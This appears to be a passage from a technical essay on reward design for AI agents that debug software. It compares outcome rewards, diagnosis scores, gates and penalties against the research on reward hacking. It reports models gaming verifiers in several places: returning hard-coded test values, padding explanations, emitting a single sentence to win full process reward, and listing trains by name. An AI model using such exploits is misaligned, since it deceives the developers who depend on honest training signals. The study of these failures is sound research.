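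GRPO complicates this by dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose all four attempts pass, two after a right diagnosis and two by luck. Their rewards are 1 + w and 1, so they lie w/2 above and below the mean, and the standard deviation is also w/2. After division the advantages are +1 and −1, whether w is 0.5 or 0.001. Even a tiny weight therefore has its full effect when every attempt passes and a reward for results alone would have no effect. In small groups, this should bring the break-even weight below the figures above. But a trivial difference between two diagnosis scores, perhaps just noise from the judge, can also produce a large update. Li and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of their updates stays proportional to the weight.

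One set of results from mathematics suggests that giving a process score a small weight can be worse than leaving it out. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained small language models on grade-school problems with different mixtures of a process score and an outcome score. Accuracy was 53.75% with the outcome score alone. It fell to 49.3% when the process score had a tenth of the total weight, but rose to 57.4% at half and 61.1% at nine-tenths. The process score alone did best, at 63.73%.

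In R = y + w × d, those mixtures have weights of about 0.11, 1 and 9, if both scores run from 0 to 1. The best mixture was therefore far above the limit that keeps every pass ahead of every failure, yet it didn't reduce accuracy. But a step in a grade-school problem leads directly to the answer. A named cause and a working repair are less closely connected, so a weight of 9 may not be harmless for agents that repair software.

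### Gates on the cause and on the result

A *gate* makes one part of the reward conditional on another. If the gate is the right cause, the reward might be

R = y + w × g × e

where g is 1 if the agent named the right service and 0 otherwise, and e scores the details, such as which piece of code leaves the connections open. An agent can't then collect partial credit for a detailed account of a fault in the wrong service. Sun, Shi and He (2026), in *TRACE*, use a gate of this kind for the diagnosis of advertising problems, where a wrong cause earns no attribution reward even if the agent identifies the affected customers. Since g × e lies between 0 and 1, the limit on w is the same as for a plain sum.

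A stricter version also makes credit for the result depend on the diagnosis, so that R = g × y. A lucky success gets a reward of 0. In the earlier example, investigating would average 0.7 and guessing 0.2, a much larger difference than any moderate weight produces. But a shop would rather have working payments and a wrong report than no payments, and this reward is 0 in both cases. It is also harder to learn from, because a policy that seldom names the right cause will produce many groups in which every attempt gets 0.

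The gate can also face the other way, with the diagnosis score paid only if the repair passes:

R = y + w × y × d

Successes now earn between 1 and 1 + w, and failures earn 0. Li and colleagues prove that every correct judgment in their system scores at least 1 more than every incorrect one, whatever the weight w. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this gate in *ReCode* for models that reason before writing a program. They argue that with a plain sum, the policy could raise its reasoning score without writing better programs, because a learned scorer is easier to exploit than a set of tests.

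This design permits very large weights on the reasoning. *StructReward* (2026), a method for models that reason about images, gives 0.10 for the right format and 0.25 for a correct answer. If the answer is correct, the model can earn up to 0.86 more for its steps, over three times the reward for the answer. If the rewards were simply added, a wrong answer with good reasoning would score higher than a correct answer with bad reasoning. Here a wrong answer earns at most 0.10. *HaPRL* (2026), which trains agents to search images for evidence, multiplies the answer score by the process score, so a correct answer with a process score of 0 earns the same as a wrong one.

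But the guarantee about individual attempts doesn't extend to the policy as a whole. Li and colleagues point out that maximising such a reward is not the same as maximising accuracy. With the gate on the result, investigating averages 0.7 × (1 + w) and guessing averages 1 + 0.2w. Investigating therefore earns more once w exceeds 0.6, even though it restores payments less often. Someone who values the diagnosis may choose to give up those repairs.

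The gate also withholds credit from the agent that named the leak but mistyped the repair. With w = 0.5, the four payment attempts earn 1.5, 1, 0 and 0. The last two are 0.625 below the mean, so training discourages the correct diagnosis as strongly as it discourages blaming fraud screening. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that sound reasoning can fail because of something as minor as a missing import, and that flawed reasoning sometimes passes. Yu and colleagues found that outcome rewards often penalise sound steps in failed attempts, and a gate on the result does not correct this.

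### Ranking attempts that had the same result

Another design compares successes only with successes and failures only with failures. The reward is R = y + r, where r is positive for attempts with better reasoning than others in their category and negative for those with worse. If r can move a success by at most p and a failure by at most f, the lowest success earns 1 − p and the highest failure earns f. Every pass beats every failure if

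p + f < 1

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) state this condition in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* for a method in which the policy compares its own attempts to repair software. The condition also follows from the score ranges in Tao, Kulikov and colleagues' *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), which combines a rule-based check of mathematical answers with a learned scorer. Tao and colleagues let the learned score move a reward by as much as 1 in either direction, so a developer has to choose the limits with the condition in mind. They used separate ranges because simply blending the two scores tended to make training unstable.

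With p and f both set to 0.3, the four payment attempts would earn 1.3, 0.7, −0.3 and 0.3. The mistyped repair now scores higher than the attack on fraud screening, which isn't possible with a gate on the result, but still lower than the lucky restart.

The weakness of these scores is that they are relative. If all four agents restore payments by restarting things, the least careless one gets a bonus for reasoning that is still wrong. Tao and colleagues stretch the scores so that the best and worst attempts in each category always get the highest and lowest scores in the range, even if they barely differ. Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by ignoring scores close to the category's average. But their main setting ranks only the failures (f = 0.15 and p = 0), so a lucky success gets the same reward as an informed one. A developer worried about lucky successes would have to rank the passes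 too.

### Charging for wrong fixes

A developer can also discourage guessing without reading the diagnosis, by making each wrong fix cost something:

R = y − c × n

where n is the number of wrong fixes and c is the cost of each. An agent that eliminates services one by one makes two wrong restarts on average before it finds the right one, so it earns 1 − 2c. An agent that knows the cause earns 1. The gap that vanished with five restarts is back, and its size is 2c.

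The penalty c for each wrong fix has to be large enough that investigating scores better than guessing, but small enough that the agent still tries to fix the fault. If the investigating agent makes one wrong fix in each failed attempt, it averages 0.7 − 0.3c, which beats guessing when c is above about 0.18. An unlucky guesser that makes four wrong restarts scores 1 − 4c. When c is above 0.25, that is less than the 0 it would get for doing nothing and leaving payments broken. So c has to fall in the narrow range between about 0.18 and 0.25. At c = 0.2, for example, investigating averages 0.64 and guessing 0.60.

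A penalty of this kind doesn't catch guesses that happen to be right the first time, as one in five will be. It also penalizes the agent for harmless experiments, such as restarting a service to test an idea, which a careful engineer will sometimes do.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) uses penalties when scoring agents that respond to simulated attacks on a computer network. The agent earns 1 point for each correct detail about the attack and 1 for each correct action to contain it. It loses 0.5 for each wrong containment action, such as isolating a healthy machine, and 0.1 for every step. Barnes reasons that if the penalty for wrong actions were small, the best policy would be to contain everything.

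If an action is right with probability p, its expected value is p − 0.5(1 − p) − 0.1, which is positive only when p is above 0.4. A guess with a 20% chance of being right loses 0.3 on average. But *OpenSec* caps the total penalty for each category of action. Once an agent reaches the cap, another wrong action loses only the 0.1 for the step, so any guess with more than a 10% chance of being right has a positive expected value.

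Barnes scored four existing models with this reward, and the results show how much such details matter. DeepSeek 3.2 had the highest average score, 3.45, although it took at least one wrong containment action in 65% of its episodes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of episodes with a wrong containment action, 45%, but also the lowest average score, 2.37. Barnes acknowledges that a model can score well by trying everything, and did not test other penalty sizes.

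### Two hackathon projects: MIRR and AgentDebuggerEnv

*MIRR* adds a diagnosis score to the reward and penalizes wrong fixes. Its documentation compares an agent that restarts all five services in turn with one that reasons first, and reports a gap of 40 points "from one design decision". But only the reasoning agent receives the 20 points for full recovery. If the other agent's last restart also restores the system, as it would after a simple crash, that agent should receive those points too.

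| Item | Trying everything, as published | Trying everything, with recovery | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 0 | 0 | +8 |
| Four wrong fixes | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Correct fix | +6 | +6 | +10 |
| Full recovery | 0 | +20 | +20 |
| Total | −2 | +18 | +38 |

The gap is then 20 points. Eight come from the diagnosis score, eight from the penalties for wrong fixes and four from the lower reward for a lucky fix. That gap assumes the worst case of four wrong fixes. With the average of two, trying everything scores 22 points and the gap is 16.

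The correction also changes how the attempts rank. In the published version, an agent that diagnoses the fault but fails to fix it would score 8 points and rank above the lucky repair, which scores −2. With the recovery points included, the lucky repair scores at least 18 and ranks higher. The example must be leaving out other sources of reward, because *MIRR* reports an average of about 81 for a simple program that looks for patterns in the logs.

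That program and a language model trained with GRPO both restored the system in 68% of episodes, but the program named the right cause about 99% of the time and the model only 61%. Two systems can therefore have the same success rate but differ widely in how often they diagnose the cause correctly. The results don't include the same model before training.

Shashaank Jain and Pranav Pulipati built the other project, *AgentDebuggerEnv*, to train a 7-billion-parameter model to repair short Python programs. They explain in *Teaching LLMs to Debug Like Engineers, Not Gamblers* that each response must contain an observation, a hypothesis about the bug and a proposed fix. A response without a hypothesis earns nothing. One grader runs the fix, and a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, scores the hypothesis from 0 to 1. That score is added to the reward for the fix, so a good hypothesis can earn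 credit even if the fix fails. Jain and Pulipati don't give the weights, so we can't tell whether a good hypothesis with a failed fix can earn more than a poor hypothesis with a fix that happens to work.

Requiring a hypothesis did not stop the model from avoiding the bug. Within the first 50 training steps, it was returning hard-coded values that satisfied the tests. Jain and Pulipati dealt with these unfaithful fixes by improving the check of the result. The grader now runs both the faulty program and the proposed fix and compares them.

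The total reward rose from about 0.4 to peaks of about 1.0 in 250 steps. Some of that increase may come from the model learning the required format, which it followed perfectly by step 50. Jain and Pulipati conclude that the model learned a general method of debugging, and Bahuguna writes that forcing agents to commit to a diagnosis changes how they behave. Neither project reports training the same model on the same tasks with a reward for results alone, so neither shows that scoring the diagnosis caused any improvement.

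## The case that a score for reasoning is one more target to game

A developer can't measure understanding directly, so a diagnosis score has to use something easier to check, such as whether the report names the right service or whether a language model rates the explanation as convincing. Sceptics expect the policy to learn whatever passes that check. If a report earns full marks for mentioning the faulty service anywhere, an agent can list all five services every time without reading any logs.

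*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. DeepSeek-AI used no learned scorers on reasoning tasks when it trained *DeepSeek-R1*. For general requests, where no rule could check the answer, it added a learned preference score only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

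### How a proxy goes wrong

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare a true reward, which expresses what the developer wants, with a *proxy*, which is the reward that training uses. If J is the average reward a policy earns, the pair is *hackable* when there are two policies π and π′ such that

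J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although two clean rooms are worth more than one. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, switching from one set of clean rooms to another can never raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

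Even that proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and does work worth 1, while one that cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy but does work worth only 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, if random choices are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

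This standard is very strict, because a reward fails it if any harmful change exists, whether or not training would find it. Outcome-only rewards fail it too. Suppose a repair and a correct diagnosis are worth 1 each in the earlier example with five free restarts. Investigating is then worth 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 and guessing 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, but a reward for results alone favours guessing, by 1 to 0.7. The theorem is therefore a reason to be wary of any proxy, and it gives no reason to prefer rewarding results over rewarding diagnoses.

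*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that is easier to apply to a training run. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy leaves a policy with a lower true reward than it had at the start.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens with learned rewards. Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. The researchers trained other models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate its ratings, and then optimised language models against the imitations. At first both ratings rose. After a while the large model's rating fell, even though the imitation's rating kept rising. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the large model's rating with the curve

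R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β are fitted constants. Specifically, d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, so the rating peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls. Larger imitations had a smaller β, which makes the peak higher and moves it to a larger d. Larger policies gained less from the training but didn't over-optimise more. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), later work found the same rise and fall in training methods with no separate reward model.

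### Learned judges of reasoning

These results concern scores for whole answers. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. They trained a small language model on competition mathematics with GRPO, using a process reward model's score as the only reward.

With one scorer, Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. Rephrasing the policy's solutions without changing the mathematics lowered the average score on new problems from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 before training, so about 43% of the gain came from style. With the other scorer, Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0. The policy had learned to write "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and stop, which earned full reward because the scorer checked only for mistakes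 and that sentence contains none.

Both runs were harsh tests because the policy had only 1.5 billion parameters, could rarely solve the problems, and received a reward that did not depend on the answer. An empty solution would get no reward under a rule like the one in *ReCode*, which rewards reasoning only if the result passes. Some scorers are also harder to exploit. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy quickly hacked a scorer trained on labelled steps, but training was more robust with a scorer built from a language model's own probabilities.

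Many proposals for scoring diagnoses use a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that a judge applies to each attempt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they asked three more capable models whether the model being trained deserved the credit it had just begun to receive on particular criteria. With the weak judge, the share of these new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

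In about a third of the cases where the judge gave undeserved credit, the criterion required several things and the answer lacked one of them. For example, a judge could give full credit to an agent that names only the ledger service, even though the rubric also requires it to name the unclosed connections.

Training with a stronger judge left some problems unsolved. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model to the original, but judges that compared the answers without a rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Most of the criteria rewarded an answer for mentioning something, so the model learned to mention more.

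### A task where a program can compute the true reasons

Mahmoud and colleagues had to rely on other language models to decide what was correct. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this by building a task in which a program can compute the right reasons exactly.

The task is to explain access decisions. An AI agent asks to use a tool, and the first matching rule in an ordered list allows or blocks the request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the destination, the user's role and whether the message contains passwords. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out the decision for each. The model being trained receives a request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining why the rules led to it.

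A set of features is *sufficient* if it determines the decision whatever the other features are. A *minimal sufficient reason* is a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any one feature were dropped.

Suppose the only rule blocks messages that send passwords to a public website, and an intern tries to send one. The passwords and the public destination together form a minimal sufficient reason for blocking it. Either one alone would leave the decision open, and it makes no difference that the sender is an intern. A request can also have several such reasons. If a message contains no passwords and goes to an internal address, either fact is enough to explain why the rules allow it.

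A program identifies the features that an explanation cites and calculates two quantities. *Precision* (P) is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. *Recall* (R) is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers, using whichever reason it covers best. The exact process reward is

2 × P × R / (P + R)

minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. For the intern's message, it compares with two simpler scores as follows.

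| Features cited | Precision | Recall | Exact reward | Recall alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords, destination | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passwords, destination, role | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Passwords | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | below 1 |

Only the exact reward falls when the explanation adds the irrelevant role.

Arunkumar and colleagues call this quantity faithfulness. It detects false causes by comparing the stated reasons with the rules' real ones, but it doesn't measure whether the model's written reasoning produced its answer.

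### Seven faulty verifiers

Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven verifiers that each differ from the exact reward in one respect, and trained the same model against each. The exact program also scored every attempt, but the training didn't use those scores.

Before training, they tested the verifiers on prepared explanations whose citations they controlled. The *selection error* is the share of pairs in which a verifier gives the worse explanation the higher score, with ties counting as half. An error of 0 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance. They also measured each verifier's bias, which is its score minus the true score, on average. A verifier with a positive bias is *optimistic*.

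The model was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and had already learned from example explanations. It trained for 150 steps on 12 sets of rules. The final scores come from 96 requests under four other sets of rules, where the model scored 0.731 before this training. Two figures in the last column are from two separate runs.

| Verifier | Difference from the exact reward | Selection error | Bias | Final true score |
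|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | None | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
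| Noise, 15% | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Treats related features as the same | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model judge | Uses a language model to identify the citations | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

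The exact reward raised the average score from 0.731 to 0.871 on rules the model had never seen. This directly supports scoring the diagnosis, because it shows that a correct score can teach a model to give better reasons.

The outcome-only reward produced no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps, because every explanation in the group stated the right decision and earned the same reward. The model finished at 0.714, not clearly different from where it started. But the prompt already included the decision, so the model could pass this check without any reasoning. Repairing a payment system is much harder, and attempts there would earn different outcome-only rewards more often.

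The sufficiency reward made the model's explanations worse. At the end of the first run, the verifier's average score on the new rules was 0.940, while the true score had fallen to 0.667. The model had learned to cite extra features. The number of features cited per explanation rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. One late explanation cited eight features to account for a blocked request when only three mattered. The verifier gave it 1.00 and the exact program gave it 0.55. The explanations became shorter, so a limit on length would not have prevented the padding. Both runs ended below the starting score, so both count as reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

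The recall-only verifier led to the same behaviour, with a reported score of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692.

Noise was about as harmful as optimism in these runs. With 30% noise, the model finished at 0.641, almost the same as in the worse sufficiency run. Optimistic verifiers did more damage relative to their selection error, and the damage didn't show in their scores. Scores from the verifier with 30% noise were low throughout, so a developer would at least have seen a sign of trouble.

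The language model judge did no measurable harm, although Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected it to. In a single run, the model finished at 0.865, level with the exact reward's average. The judge's task was easy because it only had to identify which features an explanation cited, while the exact program still supplied the right reasons. A comparable judge in software repair would check a diagnosis against a fault that the developer had planted. The result is much weaker evidence for a judge that has to determine whether a diagnosis is true without a known answer to check against.

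### What held up in replication

Arunkumar and colleagues also fitted a formula for the damage, meaning the true score that a faulty verifier costs compared with the exact reward:

damage ≈ β × s × u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps in which the attempts received different scores. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 ≈ 0.21, close to the actual loss of 0.204. It explains the outcome-only run less well, predicting about 0.07 when the loss was 0.158.

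They then rewrote the training program for different software and hardware and tried eight more configurations with two base models. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten comparisons with the exact reward, and in seven the difference was more than two standard errors. Under the same settings, the recall-only verifier did more damage (0.122) than the sufficiency verifier (0.083). Outdated rules and coarse categories again did little or no damage.

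The size of the damage did not replicate. The loss from the sufficiency verifier was between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new runs, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original ones. The researchers tested several technical explanations, including the number of trained weights and their numerical precision, but none accounted for the difference. The formula's constants also fell, to about 0.57 and 0.18. Optimistic verifiers still did more damage for a given selection error, but the ratio between the constants could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10. A developer could use selection error and bias to judge which verifier is riskier, but not to predict how much a model will lose.

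A more capable policy may be better at exploiting a faulty score. In Phi-3.5-mini, the second base model, the loss rose from a negligible 0.017 to 0.087 with more initial training on examples. But the margins of error overlap, and longer initial training did not increase the loss in Qwen3-4B. No model in the study was much larger than 4 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about today's strongest models.

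The benefit of the exact reward is also uncertain outside this task. On real, published access rules, the two models trained with it scored 0.740 and 0.745, too close to the base model's 0.728 to distinguish from chance. The model that had learned to pad scored highest, at 0.779, though this was also within the margin of error. It cited nearly everything, which raised its recall to 0.965 and more than made up for its lower precision.

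### Closing one loophole can leave another

Supporters of scoring diagnoses can cite the exact reward, while sceptics can cite the sufficiency and recall-only rewards. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that developers should test a verifier's rankings before training and add a penalty for irrelevant citations to any score based on recall or sufficiency.

For the shop's payment system, that would mean combining precision and recall in the diagnosis score. An agent that correctly names only the ledger scores 1. An agent that names one service at random scores 0.2 on average. If it names all five, its precision is 0.2 and its recall is 1, so it scores 2 × 0.2 × 1 / 1.2 ≈ 0.33. An agent that is guessing can therefore still raise its average score by naming every service. Allowing only one service per diagnosis would prevent this, but it would handle faults with several causes badly.

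*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) shows how such a fix can fail. The researchers trained a model to write critiques like the ones people write. When they scored recall, the model wrote far too many critiques. They switched to a score that combined precision and recall, but later in training the model began repeating identical critiques. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell, so they had the scorer check for repetition first.

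A developer may not notice any of this from the training data. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record of a training run gives no advantage in detecting wrong responses that the verifier accepted. It proposes checking some responses independently and using the results to correct the training. Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can also teach it to write something else.

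### Stronger checks on results

Sceptics usually prefer to leave the explanation out of the reward and make the result harder to fake. For the payment system, a developer could add hidden tests, introduce new faults in services with different names, or keep traffic running long enough to see whether the leak returns, as *Incident-Arena* does. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends attacking the verifier before training by feeding it generated inputs to find wrong answers it accepts.

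*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that a stronger check can work. Models in the study had to find a rule that explains why some trains go east and others west, such as "trains with a red car go east". An ordinary verifier checks only whether the answer gives the right direction for each train, so a model can pass by listing each train by name with its direction. The stronger verifier gives every train a new name and runs the answer again, so that a list of names fails but a real rule still works.

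They trained two copies of the same model, one with each verifier. The gap between the rewards for the original and the renamed trains kept growing with the ordinary verifier but stayed near zero with the stronger one. The ordinary verifier may become less adequate as models reason for longer. GPT-5-mini produced no list-like shortcuts at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. These results all come from one set of logic puzzles.

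In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, which trained small models to write short programs, stronger tests made the reward more accurate but did little to improve the models' ability. One version of the training used about three tests per task and the other about 105. The smaller set inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but after 400 steps, the model trained on the larger set was only 0.20 points better on new tasks.

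Hidden tests can also miss programs that don't solve the problem. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard problems and withheld up to ten tests for each. In three cases, Claude Code wrote a program that relied on a rule of thumb and passed both the visible and the hidden tests. Hidden tests added little to what language model judges found by reading the programs, although the comparison included only 12 confirmed cases of misconduct. The judges read finished code, so their success doesn't show that they could tell whether a written diagnosis was true.

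People who want to score the diagnosis reply that better checks on the result still don't reveal how the agent reached it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) makes this argument about science questions and adds that if only the final answer matters, guessing and checking is always better than giving up. The paper offers this as a conjecture about why models take shortcuts and doesn't test it with a training experiment. The argument clearly holds for the crashed service with five free restarts, though, because the guessed repair there is real.

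The train puzzles avoid this difficulty because the answer is the explanation, so running the answer tests both. Some debugging tasks could work the same way. Before repairing anything, the agent would have to submit a small change that causes the same failure in a healthy copy of the system. An agent that blamed notifications would fail, however convincing its report. This would still score the diagnosis, and an agent could game it by causing similar symptoms through a different fault. But producing the right symptoms is harder than writing a plausible diagnosis.

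## How often do agents succeed without knowing the cause?

Scoring the diagnosis matters more if agents often succeed with a wrong one. In 2026, several teams measured how often this happens by running existing agents on faults with known causes or tasks with known solutions. Apart from one experiment in *DataTrace*, these studies didn't train models, so they show how common lucky successes are but not how a reward would change them.

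### Separate scores for the diagnosis and the repair

The most direct measurement comes from *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 90 problems in site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. For each problem, the researchers start a realistic application, such as a hotel-booking site, and break it on purpose. The faults range from a missing setting to a failing disk. The agent can read logs and performance data and run commands that change the live system.

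The agent submits a diagnosis in ordinary language, then repairs the system and submits the work as finished, without being told whether the diagnosis was right. A language model compares the diagnosis with the planted fault by answering nine yes-or-no questions: three about where the fault is, three about what is wrong there, and three about how far the damage extends. The diagnosis passes if at least seven answers are favourable. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model agreed with a human expert 95 times. A separate check, written for each problem, tests on the running system whether the fault is gone and the service is healthy again.

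Clark and colleagues tested Stratus, an agent built for this kind of work, with two models, and the general coding agents Claude Code and Codex with one model each. Every agent tried every problem three times in a quiet system and three times with background noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault.

| Agent and model | Noise | Repaired after a right diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis | Gap in points | Share of repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis |
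|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 89.2% | 61.5% | 27.7 | 30% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 77.0% | 44.3% | 32.7 | 35% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | No | 67.9% | 21.7% | 46.2 | 32% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 69.9% | 24.6% | 45.3 | 36% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 83.6% | 54.1% | 29.5 | 20% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 85.8% | 60.4% | 25.4 | 30% |
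| Codex, GPT-5.4 | No | 76.2% | 34.6% | 41.6 | 16% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | Yes | 77.5% | 39.1% | 38.4 | 26% |

The agents repaired the system 68–89% of the time after a right diagnosis. After a wrong one, the rate was 25 to 46 points lower, but still as high as 62%. The last column, calculated from the overall success rates, shows the share of successful repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis. It ranges from a sixth to just over a third across the eight rows. In a quiet system, for example, Codex repaired 63.7% of the problems and got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 53.3%, so the other 10.4 points, or 16% of its repairs, followed a wrong diagnosis.

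In Wen and colleagues' theorem, right reasoning succeeds with probability a and wrong reasoning with probability b. If we treat a correct diagnosis as right reasoning, the table gives estimates of both, and a is well above b for every agent, which favours rewarding results alone.

However, the table averages over problems of very different difficulty. Easy faults are easier both to diagnose and to repair, so the averages would show a gap even if knowing the cause didn't help with the repair. This effect disappears in GRPO, which compares attempts at the same problem. Clark and colleagues don't report the gap for single problems, but they do report results for three groups of problems. On the 77 problems that come from earlier benchmarks or resemble them, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Code had gaps of 24 to 41 points in a quiet system. On the 13 new kinds of failure, neither agent did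 better after a right diagnosis. Stratus succeeded 7 times out of 13 after a right diagnosis and 16 out of 26 after a wrong one, while Claude Code succeeded 11 times out of 15 and 18 out of 24. Codex still did better after a right diagnosis, with 6 out of 10 against 10 out of 29. The numbers are small, but they suggest that how much it helps to know the cause depends heavily on the fault.

Some of the new problems involve a metastable failure, in which a system stays overloaded after the event that overloaded it has passed. Each combines a bad setting in the application with a tight limit on computing resources. The agents usually found the setting, but none identified how it interacts with the resource limit. Correcting the setting and restarting the services sometimes restored the system anyway. A diagnosis counted as wrong on these problems can therefore be partly right rather than a guess.

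The rates also depend on how strict the repair check is. Clark and colleagues note that in ITBench, an earlier benchmark, a script that keeps restarting components can pass 8 of the 18 repair problems. The restarts clear the alert without removing the defect, so an agent could pass those problems without diagnosing the fault.

### Luck, or learning from a failed repair?

Clark and colleagues saw two patterns in the repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes the agent recognised a symptom and applied a remedy that often works, without finding out why the system had failed. At other times it tried a repair, saw that the failure persisted, and formed a new hypothesis.

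Matching a remedy to a symptom counts as luck here because the agent still has the wrong cause when it finishes. Revising a hypothesis is harder to classify. An engineer might suspect fraud screening, switch it off and find that payments still fail. If she then checks the ledger and discovers the leak, her first diagnosis was wrong, but her repair wasn't lucky because she used evidence from the failed attempt.

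For Stratus, Clark and colleagues counted the repair attempts and the commands that only read information during the repair.

| Model | Noise | Attempts after a right diagnosis | Attempts after a wrong diagnosis | Read commands after a right diagnosis | Read commands after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 1.88 | 3.82 | 17.3 | 66.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 1.55 | 1.61 | 13.2 | 21.6 |
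| Kimi K2.5 | No | 1.79 | 1.90 | 19.3 | 26.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 1.56 | 1.51 | 16.4 | 21.2 |

With Sonnet 4.6 in a quiet system, the agent made twice as many attempts after a wrong diagnosis and read almost four times as much, which looks more like renewed investigation than blind retrying. But the averages include runs that never succeeded, and an agent that keeps failing makes more attempts. In the other three rows, the number of attempts hardly changes, so a long series of trials can't be the usual explanation for repairs after a wrong diagnosis. The agent did read somewhat more in every case.

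The benchmark doesn't include a second diagnosis after the repair, so nobody knows how many agents had found the real cause by then. The last column of the first table therefore overstates how often agents finished with a false belief about the cause. A second diagnosis would help if agents had to explain what was wrong and not just name the service whose restart worked.

The timing would also matter in training, because if a developer scored only the first diagnosis, an agent that later corrected itself would get no more reward than one that never understood the fault.

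### Right answers without the evidence

Researchers raised a similar question about school mathematics before agents of this kind existed. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on the steps of a solution with feedback on its answer. According to *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), which cites that work, one advantage of feedback on steps is that it can correct a mistake midway through a solution that still ends in the right answer. Researchers have since named one such mistake, an unsupported leap to the correct answer, a "Miracle Step". *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) identifies false positives, solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, as the main weakness of checking final answers. In its experiments on mathematics, models that learned to judge solutions from labels on each step did better than models that learned from outcomes, however much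 data they had.

In fault diagnosis, an agent may name the right cause without having established it. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in systems made up of many services, and *DataTrace* measured it in data pipelines. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) looked for a related problem, the "Lucky Pass", in coding agents. The three studies define an unsupported success differently.

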